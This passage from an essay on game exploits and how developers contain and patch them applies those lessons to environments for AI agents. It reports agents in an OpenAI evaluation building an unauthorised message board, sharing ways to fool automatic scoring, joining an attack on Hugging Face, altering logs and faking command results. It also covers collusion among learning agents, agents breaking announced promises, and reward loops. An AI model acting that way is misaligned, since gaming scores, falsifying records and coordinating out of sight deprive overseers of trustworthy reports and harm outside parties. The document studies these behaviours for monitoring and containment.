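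Although nobody had saved the recordings to catch this bug, they were useful because they preserved what a participant could see as well as what the players did. Researchers who run learning agents could likewise store each agent's observations and the files and messages it opened. If they later find a leak, such as a file that reveals opponents' positions, they can check every earlier run for agents that had access to it.

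In Valve's Dota 2, some players used outside software to read information that the game kept on their computers but did not show them. Valve fixed the problem and added a section of data that the game would never read in normal play. Any account that read this section was almost certainly using the software. In February 2023, Valve announced that it had banned more than 40,000 accounts on this basis.

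This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because ordinary players could not trigger the alarm by playing well or strangely. If the detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged only one innocent account in a million, it would flag about one innocent player alongside the 4,750 colluders. But this method finds only people who use that kind of software, and it can't detect collusion.

The same trap might be less reliable with AI agents. An agent with permission to explore a computer may open every file in a folder, including one that no task requires, even if it isn't looking for an advantage. Researchers would need to put the data where agents have no permission to go, or check whether the agent used what it found.

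### Collusion among learning agents

Schroeder de Witt argues in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that AI systems should not be tested for collusion only in isolation. But comparing agents with each other is difficult, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Four human-controlled characters that take the same route all day are suspicious, but a hundred honest agents running on the same model might all walk to the same mine because they all judge it to be the best one.

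Researchers can help distinguish coordination from similarities caused by a shared model by running the same agents with and without a way to observe or message one another. Similar behaviour in both conditions probably comes from the shared model. If two agents start sparing each other only when they can communicate, they are more likely to be coordinating. Agents might also recognise a partner from its moves, so researchers should test them with different partners.

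Training can give agents a reason to favour one another without any agreement. PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains three agents. An adversary designs environments such as mazes, and a protagonist and an antagonist try to solve them. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's. This is meant to produce mazes that can be solved, since the antagonist solves them, but that the protagonist still has to learn.

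The adversary gets the same reward whatever causes the gap between the two agents' scores. If the antagonist tends to turn left, for example, the adversary can get more reward by putting the exit on the left. This would favour the antagonist without the adversary sending it a message, and neither agent's score would look strange.

A researcher could look for collusion between the adversary and the antagonist by testing the antagonist and the protagonist on mazes that the adversary did not design. Suppose the antagonist solves 90% of the adversary's mazes and the protagonist solves 30%, but each solves 60% of randomly generated ones. The adversary may have found a real weakness in the protagonist, or it may have fitted its mazes to the antagonist's habits. The second explanation becomes more likely if training on those mazes doesn't improve the protagonist's results on other mazes.

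Recent tests with language models show that a single signal can be misleading. The sham coffee sales between two copies of GPT-6 Astra were easy to spot because the prices were absurd, but agents' messages are harder to interpret. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of several economic games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do, and then acted. They were studying broken promises rather than collusion, but a monitor might well treat broken promises as a sign of collusion.

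In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all of them do better if everyone orders a cheap one. Five copies of Llama 4 Maverick ordered a different meal from the one they had announced 98.4% of the time, and five copies of GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time. The Llama agents announced expensive meals and then almost always ordered cheap ones, earning an average of 2.99 points, just short of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered cheaply. The GPT agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points. A monitor that only counted broken promises would not have distinguished the Llama agents' near-perfect cooperation from the GPT agents' failure to cooperate.

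Unequal earnings can also mislead a monitor. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others largely ignored them. This produced gaps in earnings that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A monitor who saw one model's agents consistently earning more might suspect a secret agreement, when the gap came from how the models responded to announcements.

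Researchers can ask agents to write down their plans, which gives them evidence that game developers lack. In the games where agents broke the most promises, their private plans already included breaking more than 90% of the promises they broke. But a written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, and an agent can later depart from its plan. In a game where one player must accept a loss to save the whole group, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises appeared in its plans.

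## Containing an exploit while it spreads

In the first months of Ultima Online, players could copy gold and magical reagents almost at will. The programmers noticed the bug quickly but took a long time to fix it, and meanwhile copied gold flooded every world the game then had. Simpson reports estimates that prices rose by a factor of hundreds of thousands to millions. Gold became useless for trade, so players bartered or gave things away.

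Simpson thought the game was still fun because gold bought little that players wanted except reagents, which they could also copy. But the designers never managed to remove the gold from the game. They thought players would not accept a tax. When they had shopkeepers sell an expensive blue suit of armour, players who specialised in making armour protested that they couldn't make it in blue. Then they auctioned a special red hair dye. Players queued for hours, and staff had to put up partitions to stop them cutting in line and post guards to break up fights. The auction raised a lot of gold but took too much work to be worthwhile.

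### Hacker's Law

Simpson writes that every subscriber knew about an exploit within hours of its discovery. Fans had built thousands of web pages about the game, some more up to date than the developers' documents. About 100,000 players were looking for faults, and often only one programmer understood the code well enough to fix them. Simpson therefore proposed "Hacker's Law", which states that "exploits will always be found faster than fixes".

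Almost by definition, the exploits on record were used before developers fixed them, because a fault fixed before anyone uses it never becomes a famous exploit. The more useful question is whether developers can stop an exploit before it spreads widely, and the record on that is mixed.

In May 2013, Blizzard released an update to Diablo III in the Americas that let players sell gold in stacks of 10 million instead of 1 million. Players found that cancelling a gold auction now returned twice the amount they had listed. Live streams soon made the trick public, according to Engadget's *Diablo 3 patch 1.08 has gold duplication bug, Blizzard working on fix* (2013). Blizzard closed the auction houses and had a fix ready by midnight. In a statement reproduced in PureDiablo's *Blizzard’s Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping*, production director John Hight says that only 415 players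 used the bug for personal gain. Players needed billions of gold to use the trick, so most people who saw the streams could not have copied it.

The starbase exploit in EVE Online lasted for years, but CCP Lilith reports that relatively few players used it. Those players had good reason to keep it secret, because more producers would have lowered the price of their goods and made discovery more likely.

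Even a timely fix can fail. In October 2007, some players of Kingdom of Loathing, a browser game, found a way to create meat, the game's currency. The developer patched the fault before the exploit could spread, according to KoL Wiki's *Bugmeat*, but the same players got around the patch in December.

Hacker's Law also leaves out what a developer can do without a fix. Blizzard, for example, could close the auction houses without understanding the bug.

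### Why a few hours matter

Suppose 10 players know an exploit and the number of users doubles every two hours. After *t* hours there are 10 × 2<sup>*t*/2</sup> users, or 640 after 12 hours and 40,960 after 24. In a game with 100,000 players, growth would slow as users increasingly told people who already knew. Logistic growth, a standard model of this effect, gives about 636 users after 12 hours and 29,000 after 24.

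The amount of copied gold depends on how many players are copying it and for how long. If the number of users kept doubling at the same rate, players would spend a total of about 1,800 hours using the exploit in the first 12 hours and about 118,000 hours in the first 24. If each copied 10,000 gold an hour, the total would grow from 18 million to almost 1.2 billion. If staff left a report unread overnight, for eight hours, the number of users would grow to 16 times what it was.

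Slowing the spread helps as much as responding faster. If the number of users doubled every four hours instead of every two, there would be only 640 after a day. Developers have a reason to ask people not to publish a method, but players may publish it anyway if nobody responds to their reports. In November 2021, players of New World, an online role-playing game from Amazon Games, posted instructions for duplicating furniture on the game's forums. They said they had reported the problem privately and that Amazon had done nothing, according to PC Gamer's *Amazon Games switches off New World's entire economy*.

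Learning agents can share a discovery much faster than human players. Suppose 1,000 agents use one shared memory and read it every 10 minutes. If one of them records a profitable trick, all 1,000 can have it within 10 minutes. If the number of people using a trick doubled every two hours, it would take about 20 hours to grow from one to 1,000. Agents can also share weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts during training, so a single update reaches every copy at once. But one success may change the weights only slightly, so the trick might need many rewarded repetitions before most copies used it.

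Copies of one model may not need to communicate to end up using the same exploit, since they tend to make the same choices. In the example above, if 640 copies found an exploit independently, its spread would be 12 hours ahead of one that 10 players found.

### How cheating spreads between players

The doubling calculation assumes that people who learn about an exploit will use it. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) tested whether contact with cheaters makes players more likely to cheat. The data came from PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (PUBG), a shooting game in which up to 100 players fight until one player or team is left. The cheaters used forbidden software, for example to aim automatically or see through walls.

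The data covered 1,146,941 matches among almost 2 million players on one South Korean platform in March 2019. The platform's operator banned 6,161 of the players, or 0.3%, for cheating. About 60% of players had been in at least one match with a cheater, so meeting one did not turn most people into cheaters.

Kim and Tsvetkova counted how often a player saw someone cheat, or was killed by a cheater, and then began cheating within seven days. To estimate how many of these sequences would occur by chance, they kept the events of each match but shuffled the players involved, and repeated this 1,000 times. If a cheater killed player A, who began cheating three days later, the shuffled version might have the cheater kill player B instead. If cheating does not spread, the real matches should contain about as many of these sequences as the shuffled ones.

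The researchers shuffled players only within their own teams, because friends who play together may already have similar attitudes to cheating. They also shuffled cheaters separately, since cheaters kill more opponents.

Players who had both observed cheaters and been killed by them started cheating more often than chance would predict. The evidence was strongest for players who had been through each experience at least twice. Players who had only observed cheaters, or only been killed by them, did not start cheating more often than chance.

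The method cannot show how large the effect is, and Kim and Tsvetkova describe the spread as weak. They had to estimate when each cheater began, and for about 70% they assumed a start two days before the ban. They also could not tell whether players recognised the cheaters they met. They counted a player as an observer if a cheater killed at least two others while the player was still in the match. A stricter definition requiring five kills gave similar results.

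An exploit might spread more easily than cheating did in PUBG, because a player who copies gold doesn't have to find and install forbidden software. Copied gold also harms players who never meet the exploiter, because it raises prices for everyone. Simpson saw a similar reaction in Ultima Online, where some players ran programs that made goods automatically. Others complained that these players were getting ahead unfairly, then used the complaint to justify their own cheating. Visibly stopping an exploit may therefore discourage further cheating as well as protect the economy, because fewer players will feel that they are losing out by being honest.

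### The OpenAI message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. Some of them set up a message board without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Much of this was about how to fool the evaluation's automatic scoring. About 700 agents went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

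The board gained its first 50 members in hours but took days to reach 1,200, so it did not double steadily like the example. Many of the later members came from new groups of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Most agents in the evaluation never took part. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the board may have spread methods of cheating more than the willingness to cheat. Still, some agents cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue.

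OpenAI cleared the original board without realising what it was, and agents later set it up again. Deleting a channel does little if the agents can still remember what they learned there or can easily create another.

### Emergency measures and their costs

A developer who discovers an exploit while it is spreading has several options, and most of them also affect players who did nothing wrong.

| Measure | Effect on new copies | Effect on existing copies | Cost to innocent players |
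|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one feature | Stops them if staff have found the right feature | None | They lose that feature for a while |
| Halt all trade | Stops them only if copying requires trade | Keeps them from reaching more players | They can't buy, sell or pay one another |
| Roll back the whole game | None until staff fix the fault | Removes all copies made since the backup | They lose all progress since the backup |
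| Remove the gains | None | Removes those that staff can trace | Some lose goods they bought honestly |
| Ban the exploiters | Stops those accounts | Removes whatever those accounts still hold | Some may be banned by mistake |

Many Diablo III players asked for a complete rollback. Blizzard refused because it would have meant a long shutdown and the loss of everything players had achieved since the update. Suppose 100,000 people had each played for two hours. A rollback would have erased 200,000 hours of play, while checking 415 accounts at two hours each would have taken staff 830 hours. Blizzard locked the accounts of the exploiters and of people holding gold or items for them. It then banned some of these accounts and rolled others back individually. The auction houses stayed closed until staff had audited every transaction from that period. When Hight wrote the statement, Blizzard had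 recovered more than 85% of the excess gold.

In October 2021, an update to Amazon's New World let characters move to other servers, and a fault in this feature allowed some players to send gold to another character and still keep it. Amazon first paused only character transfers, as PCGamesN's *New World character transfers are on hold* reports. But players found other ways to duplicate gold, and on 1 November Amazon disabled every way of moving wealth between players, including the trading post and guild treasuries.

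Forum posts by three Amazon staff members, Luxendra, TrevzorFTW and Lane, show the problems this caused for players. Groups that owned territory could not collect the money to maintain it, and other players had trouble paying their taxes. Archers worried about running out of ammunition, and staff suggested that they make their own. Amazon promised to compensate players who fell behind on their payments.

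The shutdown also created a new exploit. While coin transfers were off, a failed payment towards a town improvement could return money that the player had never spent. Amazon warned players not to use this exploit and said it would remove the gold before restoring trade. Trade resumed on 2 November, but Amazon had to halt it again less than two weeks later because of the furniture exploit, according to International Business Times' *'New World' Trading Disabled Again Due To Another Duplication Exploit*.

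Luxendra reported on 15 November that a first round of bans on 2 November had removed more than 80% of the value of the copied coins and items. Staff then needed almost two weeks to trace the rest, and during that time the remaining copies particularly harmed players trying to earn the best equipment. Staff banned another 460 players, bringing the total to more than 1,200, and this removed 98% of what remained. If both figures are right, at most 0.4% of the copied wealth was left (0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004), though the figures cover only copies that Amazon knew about. Amazon did not ban players who had found the fault by accident and not exploited it.

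Kingdom of Loathing had a much larger flood of currency on 8 August 2004. An item called a meat vortex normally took some of a player's meat, the game's currency. If the player had none, the result was a negative number, which that part of the database could not store. The number wrapped round to the top of the range, like a car's odometer running backwards past zero. A player who should have had −1 meat received 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, or about 18.4 quintillion.

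Players bought out the shops in the game's mall within hours, according to KoL Wiki's *Black Sunday*. The Escapist's *The Economics of Meat* describes shopkeepers raising prices to protect their stock, so that goods once worth a few thousand meat soon cost billions.

Many players wanted a rollback here too. The game's developer, known as Jick, wrote that day that he would rather put up with the economic problems for a few days than make "a hasty decision" with terrible consequences he had not foreseen. His announcements, collected in KoL Wiki's *History of Loathing (2004)*, show that he still acted at once to limit the damage. He let shopkeepers set a daily limit on how many of an item each customer could buy, so that nobody could empty a shop and resell everything at a profit. Three days later, he raised the price cap in mall shops from 99,999 meat to 999,999,999. The old cap had probably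 made it harder for shopkeepers to protect their stock.

Jick then added ways to destroy the extra meat. A character called Don Pygoscelis automatically took large amounts from exploiters. A new shop sold a "Mr. Exploiter" badge, which did nothing, for a billion meat. Players could also donate towards a huge cannon, and one player gave 150 billion meat in a single day, according to KoL Wiki's *The Huge Cannon*. Destroying the most meat that one use of the bug could create would have taken about 123 million donations of that size. Voluntary spending could not have solved the problem without direct removal. Even with both, prices took months and years to come down, as KoL Wiki's *Meatsink* describes.

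The bans after the 2007 exploit also took very rare items out of circulation. The exploiters had bought these items with their meat, and no one could access them once the developers disabled the accounts. Other players protested, so the developers held raffles to put more of the items into circulation.

### What to prepare beforehand

Developers can make these choices easier by preparing before release. A rollback needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the game from before the exploit began. Suppose staff take 12 hours to notice an exploit and the game saves a checkpoint every 24 hours. On average, the last clean checkpoint will date from about 12 hours before the exploit began, so players will lose about 24 hours of progress. Saving a checkpoint every hour would reduce the average loss to about 12.5 hours, but only faster detection could reduce it much further.

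Checkpoints also need to be complete. In October 2005, Jick accidentally deleted Kingdom of Loathing's data tables. Most had a backup from the day before, but KoL Wiki's *White Wednesday* reports that others had last been fully backed up seven weeks earlier. Restoring tables from different dates may create new faults, such as returning an item to a player who has since sold it. It is safer to practise a full restoration on a separate server.

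For learning agents, a checkpoint should include the world and the agents' weights, memories and stored messages. If researchers restore only the world, the agents will still know the exploit and can repeat it immediately, while restoring only the agents will leave the copied money in the world. Researchers should also remove the exploit from any stored experience they plan to train the agents on, or the agents may learn it again.

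Feature switches let staff turn off one part of a game without closing all of it. Staff should test each switch in advance, since New World's emergency measures, which stopped trade, created a new fault. They should also decide what happens to rent, taxes and other deadlines while players can't earn or send money. In an environment for agents, useful switches would stop transfers between agents, prevent new entries in shared memory and pause weight updates. Pausing weight updates would let researchers watch the agents without training them further on the exploit. A staff member with permission to use the switches needs to be available at all hours.

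Releasing an update in one region first can limit the damage further. Blizzard released the Diablo III update in the Americas first, so it was able to remove the gold bug before players elsewhere received the update.

Staff need logs that survive the emergency, including any rollback, to identify the exploiters afterwards. According to Luxendra, Amazon could trace copied goods through later trades because New World's telemetry recorded every transaction. Agents may also try to change the logs. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the OpenAI investigation under the same title, reports that agents altered some of the logs they could reach, but the investigators did not see them edit the master record. More than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' data contained command results that agents had faked, mostly in small and obvious tests. Because a transcript can contain faked results even if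 agents cannot edit it, researchers also need a separate record from the machine that runs the commands.

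## Deciding whether to patch, and what to change

Developers rarely hesitate to fix a duplication bug, because copying gold is unfair to players who earned theirs. It is harder to decide what to do about an unplanned or seemingly unfair strategy that may turn out to be good for the game.

### Tests for intervention

Developers can ask four things about a strategy before they change it:

- Does it reduce the variety of play?
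- Does it let players avoid a skill that the game exists to exercise?
- Does it harm people who never agreed to take part?
- Might it have a counter that players haven't found yet?

Developers can answer the question about variety with usage figures and payoff matrices, and Riot's thresholds for League of Legends make this a routine check. The other questions need more judgement. In Ultima Online, the group that bought up every shop's magical reagents had to organise secure warehouses and a way to share out the stock. Simpson calls this the kind of event a designer hopes the rules will make possible. But the scheme also affected players who wanted nothing to do with it, and although it amused a minority, the majority demanded that the developer stop "the Mafia".

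In *Playing to Win Overview*, David Sirlin, a game designer who played Street Fighter in tournaments, argues for leaving strong tactics alone. He says players often call a tactic "cheap" because they have not learned to beat it. A throw in Street Fighter, for example, damages an opponent who is blocking. Someone who loses to five throws in a row may want a rule against them, but without throws a player could block forever. Sirlin writes that most tactics that look unbeatable have counters, although these can be hard to find, and that players then look for counters to the counters. In his experience, 99% of claims that something is too powerful to allow are wrong.

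The payoff matrix described earlier shows how much a counter can matter. Strategy D beat each of A, B and C in 55% of matches, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to play D. Suppose players now discover E, which beats D 60% of the time but beats A, B and C only 40% of the time. At the new equilibrium, D makes up 40% of play, E 20%, and A, B and C about 13% each. Relative to a 50% win rate, D gains 2 percentage points from its matches against A, B and C (0.4 × 5) and loses 2 to E (0.2 × 10), so it wins half its matches.

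The effective number of strategies is now about 4.5, compared with 1 when everyone played D and 3 before D appeared. If the developer had removed D immediately, players would have had no reason to use E, and the number would have stayed at 3.

Sirlin applies the same reasoning to bugs. In Street Fighter Alpha 2, a bug let players land the game's most powerful attack on any opponent who was not already blocking low when it began, because the opponent could not crouch in time. Exploiting the bug became the dominant tactic, players developed new strategies around it, and Sirlin thinks the result was a great game.

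Sirlin accepts that tournament organisers should ban bugs that freeze the game and bugs that only one side of the machine can use. He would also ban the rare option that makes everything else pointless, such as the character Akuma, who by his estimate wins at least nine matches out of ten against every other character. When expert play leaves only one good strategy, he blames the developer, not the players. His advice is mainly for players and organisers, who can't change the code, so it leaves developers more room to intervene than it may seem.

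Sirlin's argument also depends on features of fighting games that persistent worlds lack. Both fighters usually have the same options, the match ends in minutes, and the loser starts the next one with a full health bar. In a persistent world, a player who waits a month for a counter may lose a month's income, and wealth gained from the exploit stays in the economy after the counter appears. If the players are learning agents, each rewarded use of the exploit can also make them more likely to use it again.

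Counters can take a long time to appear even when many experts are looking for them. League's lead gameplay designer, Matthew Leung-Harrison, said in a 2026 interview with Sheep Esports that professional teams have little time to practise, and that a team may prepare a new pick for weeks only for opponents to ban it. He gave the example of the European team G2, which surprised the Korean team Gen.G with the pairing of Kog'Maw and Lulu. Gen.G had no good counter, although the pairing had been playable all along.

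He concluded that developers might sometimes need to push players to use hidden options, but also that teams explore more when the game stays stable, because they spend less time adapting to patches.

Every patch also burdens players. In Riot's surveys, people who play a lot usually wanted more changes, while many average players struggled to keep up with large updates. Leung-Harrison said the number of changes in 2025 felt like too much for players. A developer who judged demand for a patch from forum posts would mostly hear from people who play a lot.

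A reasonable compromise is to contain serious harm immediately and set a deadline for deciding whether to patch anything else. Meanwhile, the developer can train exploiter agents against the strong strategy. If the agents find a counter that people could carry out, the developer has a good reason to wait for players to find it too.

### Accidents that developers kept

Some of the most popular techniques in games began as accidents. Noritaka Funamizu, the producer of *Street Fighter II*, was checking the game for bugs before its release in 1991 when he noticed that a player with precise timing could land a second blow before a target recovered from the first. He thought the timing was too difficult for most people and didn't remove the effect. Players learned to link several blows into "combos", and fighting games have built on the idea ever since. *Super Street Fighter II*, released in 1993,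 counted the hits on screen and awarded points for them.

In the 1996 shooter *Quake*, players found that if they jumped and fired a rocket at the floor, the explosion would throw them much higher than an ordinary jump. The developers had made explosions push players, but had not expected players to use this to reach ledges and take shortcuts through the levels. Later designers adopted rocket jumping, and Valve's *Team Fortress 2* has a rocket launcher that does no damage, so that players can practise the technique.

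Both accidents do well on the four tests. They gave players more to do, added a skill instead of removing one, and were available to everyone. They also had built-in limits, since a player who mistimes a combo is open to attack and a rocket jump takes health from the player who does it. A technique that let one player leap across the map without losing health would probably have made much of the map irrelevant.

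These examples don't show how often a developer should keep a bug, because people remember the ones that turned out well and rarely discuss the many small ones that developers left in and that made a game slightly worse.

### Three kinds of fix

Once developers decide to act, they can repair the fault, forbid the behaviour or change what it pays.

| Fix | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
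| Repair the fault | The code does something that nobody intended | Other play may depend on the fault |
| Forbid the behaviour | Staff can define it exactly and detect it reliably | Players stay just inside the rule, and innocent players break it by accident |
| Change what it pays | The behaviour is harmless in small amounts or looks like honest play | The new price may be too low to matter or so high that it ends honest play too |

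Fixing the code is usually the best response to a bug because it leaves players no charge or rule to evade. For example, once CCP knew why EVE Online's faulty reactors produced goods from nothing, it had no reason to charge players for using them or to police their use.

Repair works less well when the trouble comes from how several intended rules combine. When Sirlin rebalanced the Street Fighter game for a 2008 remake, he tried to weaken Akuma enough to give players a 17th character for tournaments. Akuma ended up much weaker, but a bug still left him too strong to allow.

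Sirlin argues that bans should be enforceable, discrete and warranted. A rule is discrete if everybody can tell exactly when a player has broken it. In *What Should Be Banned?*, he gives the example of banning a card in the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering, since a player either has the card in the deck or doesn't. By contrast, if a rule bans hiding for three minutes, players can hide for 2 minutes 59 seconds. In a mailbag for *Playing to Win*, Sirlin says they should do so, since it is legal, and that organisers should replace the rule with one that deals with the underlying problem. He also rejects rules against using "too many" of a move, because nobody can say how many that is.

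A narrow ban can make a broader one unnecessary. Super Smash Bros. tournaments seldom ban a whole character, and SmashWiki's *Character legality* notes that organisers can sometimes avoid doing so by dealing with a problematic technique instead.

A penalty also has to outweigh the gain. If a forbidden act earns a player *g*, staff catch a share *q* of cases and the penalty is *F*, the act is unprofitable on average when *qF* is greater than *g*. For a gain of 100 gold and a one-in-five chance of detection, the penalty must exceed 500 gold. If the same detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent players, a penalty of that size takes an average of about 5 gold from every innocent player. Raising the penalty to make up for poor detection therefore also increases innocent players' losses.

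Developers who change the reward for a behaviour don't have to catch anybody, because the new reward applies to everyone who does it. But they have to decide how large the reward should be, and they usually learn whether they chose well only after release.

### Vendor fees and purchase limits in Ultima Online

Players in Ultima Online used vendors as safe storage by asking prices that no customer would pay. Some put up tents just to have somewhere to attach a vendor, which used up land and cluttered the countryside.

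A ban would have failed Sirlin's test, because staff could not easily tell a storage price from an optimistic one. The designers instead based the rent on the owner's asking price. If the rent were 1% of that price a day, an honest seller asking the normal 100 gold for a sword would pay 1 gold a day, while an owner asking 100,000 to keep buyers away would pay 1,000. An owner who lowered the price to save rent would risk losing the sword to a customer. Economists have proposed similar property taxes, in which owners declare a value, pay tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that amount. Simpson writes that the change deterred storage "dramatically".

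Tailors made surplus clothes while practising, and when shopkeepers refused to buy them, many players reported the refusal as a bug. The designers then let shopkeepers pay with newly created gold, but capped purchases at about 10 items an hour. The cap kept players from using macros (programs that repeat mouse movements and clicks) to make and sell shirts all day.

The limit capped the total gold that shops created as well as each player's income. If 200 shops each bought 10 shirts an hour at 5 gold apiece, they would create at most 10,000 gold an hour, whether 20 or 20,000 players ran macros. Simpson says the resulting inflation went almost unnoticed compared with the damage from copied gold. But macro users could fill a shared limit first and leave nothing for the beginners it was meant to help.

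### Lane swaps in League of Legends

Riot tried several kinds of fix in turn to stop lane swaps in League of Legends. The game's map has three lanes. A team normally sends one player to the top lane, one to the middle and two to the bottom, while the fifth, the jungler, hunts monsters between the lanes. Players earn gold and experience by killing minions, computer-controlled soldiers that march down each lane towards the turrets that guard it.

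In a lane swap, a team starts the match by sending its two bottom-lane players to the top lane, where they usually outnumber a single opponent. According to Sheep Esports' *After years of omnipresence, Riot Games is heavily nerfing lane swaps*, teams did this to protect characters who are weak early, avoid an aggressive pair of opponents and destroy turrets sooner.

In patch notes quoted in Sacco's *LoL patch 25.05 to make early game lane swapping ‘non-viable’* (2025), Riot objected that lane swaps made some champions nearly unplayable because they could not survive being outnumbered. Riot also said that swaps deprived viewers of evenly matched duels and that even professionals did not much enjoy swapping. In a statement reproduced in TACTER's *LoL 25.S1.5 Patch Notes* (2025), Leung-Harrison added that swaps stopped the best top-lane players from facing each other. He also wanted professional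 matches to look as much as possible like the game everyone else plays.

On the four tests, swaps reduced variety and let teams avoid a skill that Riot considers central. But swapping well takes skill too. *LoL First Stand Picks and Bans* (2025) warned that a rule against swaps could hurt Team Liquid, which was known for doing them well. Ruddy Regan, a critic whose post Sacco reproduces, saw swapping as part of the game's natural progress towards being "solved".

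#### The detection rule

Riot first made the outer turrets in the top and middle lanes tougher early in the match, so that teams that swapped lanes would gain less. This did not work. Riot said that any gold reward for the turrets large enough to outweigh the benefits of skipping the normal start would upset the rest of the game.

On 5 March 2025, Riot therefore added a rule that came close to a ban. If two players other than the jungler spent time together in the top or middle lane between 1:30 and 3:30 on the match clock, the game showed a warning and then applied these penalties:

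- The two players earned 50% less gold and experience from minions, and this continued for 20 seconds after they left the top lane or 6 seconds after they left the middle.
- The defending turret took 95% less damage and did ten times its normal damage to minions.
- The nearest defender received the gold and experience from minions that the turret or friendly minions killed.
- In the top lane, the turret also did ten times its normal damage to champions, and a defender standing under it took half damage.

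Riot also closed some ways around the rule. A team might have disguised a swap by giving a second player the item that marks a jungler, so the game also counted junglers if a team had more than one. Teams with no jungler, which appeared in fewer than 1% of games, were exempt. Riot had planned to stop checking the middle lane at 2:15 but extended the check to 3:30 to prevent tricks at First Stand, an international tournament that month.

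Leung-Harrison called the rule temporary and "heavy handed by necessity", and he expected it to penalize some innocent players, such as one who uses a champion's invisibility to ambush an opponent in another lane at the start of the match. Before the release, AltChar's *League of Legends* (2025) warned that players could walk into a teammate's lane to trigger the penalties. Leung-Harrison promised to detect and punish anyone who did this, so Riot needed a second rule to prevent abuse of the first.

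Riot had written the rule for professionals, but after the release it found that the rule was affecting about 5% of games in solo queue, the ranked mode that most people enter without a full team, according to Sheep Esports. Some players triggered it just by raiding enemy territory a little late. Riot made the window end earlier, at 3:00 in the top lane and 2:15 in the middle. It also planned clearer messages so that players could tell a warning from a penalty.

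The rule worked as Riot intended at First Stand. No team swapped lanes at the start of a match, according to Dot Esports' *Riot Phroxzon ‘happy’ with lane swap, Atakhan changes* (2025). In the opening series, Team Liquid did try a swap about six minutes into the third game, and Karmine Corp quickly matched it (Enriquez, 2025, *Team Liquid vs Karmine Corp to kick off FST 2025*). Riot had chosen not to restrict later swaps because they bring smaller benefits and look more like ordinary play.

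#### Role quests

In January 2026, Riot removed the detection rule and introduced role quests, which reward players for staying in their own lane. *Patch 26.1 Notes* (Cabreros and House, 2026) describes a quest for each player's assigned position. A top-lane player needs 1,200 points to complete theirs, and earns 2 for each minion killed in the top lane but only 1 for a minion killed elsewhere. The player also earns 8 points every 5 seconds in or near the top lane, and 1 point every 3 seconds elsewhere.

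If the player kills six minions a minute, they earn 96 + 12 = 108 points a minute in the top lane and finish the quest in about 11 minutes. Elsewhere, they earn 20 + 6 = 26 points a minute and need 46 minutes. The reward includes 600 experience, 12.5% more experience from then on and a higher maximum level. Bottom-lane players get extra gold instead. Before level 3, players also earn 25% less gold and experience from minions outside their own lane, half the reduction under the old rule.

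Role quests penalize accidental visits much less than the detection rule did. A top-lane player who spends ten seconds in the wrong lane loses about 14 points, or 8 seconds of progress. But a team that swapped lanes for two minutes would lose some early gold and experience and delay the top-lane reward by only about a minute and a half. A professional team might accept that to escape a very bad match-up.

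Riot Games said the faster progress in a player's own lane allowed it to remove lane-swap detection, but it does not appear to have published figures on how often professional teams swapped lanes in 2026. Iida (飯田) reports that a designer's review of that year's World Championship covered other problems. Riot had succeeded in keeping long-range champions from taking over the supporting role in the bottom lane, but teams then kept choosing the same few bottom-lane pairings.

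Role quests also had side effects. Champions who roam between lanes or fight minions behind the enemy's turrets struggled to complete their quests, and players were unsure which areas counted toward them. Riot announced in April that it would adjust those areas and make the quests more forgiving, according to *All gameplay changes coming to League of Legends Season 2 of 2026* (LCS Eevee, 2026).

Some professional teams also looked for unintended uses of the quests. In a Benelux league match, three Frites Esports Club players took the quest meant for the support, the player who assists the bottom-lane damage dealer. RFT.GG's *This policy was introduced globally at the start of the 2026 Season* (2026) reports that Riot then confirmed professional players may not switch roles to share a quest. Riot said it had told leagues and organisers about the policy before the season, but the rulebooks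 did not include it. The policy is easy to enforce because the game records who takes each quest.

Riot therefore still needed a ban alongside the new incentives. It uses the incentives for behaviour that is sometimes legitimate, such as visiting another lane, and the ban for one specific act that few ordinary players would miss. Leung-Harrison says Riot is still trying to give players clear roles without dictating their choices. For example, the bottom-lane quest gives gold so that it suits many kinds of champion.

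### Choosing a fix for an AI environment

Researchers who run environments for learning agents have much the same options. They can fix the simulator, penalise an action or change the reward. They can also retrain the agents, which game developers can't do with players.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows the difference between fixing a simulator and penalising an action. Seekers could ride on boxes because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. Researchers could stop this by letting agents push themselves only when their feet touch the ground. In rare cases, hiders also learned to run away with a box forever. OpenAI prevented this by penalising agents that left the play area. The penalty meets Sirlin's conditions because the simulator tracks every agent's exact position and no legitimate strategy requires leaving. A wall would also have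 worked unless agents found a way over it.

#### Changing the reward

Researchers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but the agent can sometimes collect these repeatedly by looping through the same actions. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

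Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add guidance without creating such loops. The designer gives each state *s* of the world a value Φ(*s*), such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where *γ* is the factor by which the agent discounts a reward one step later.

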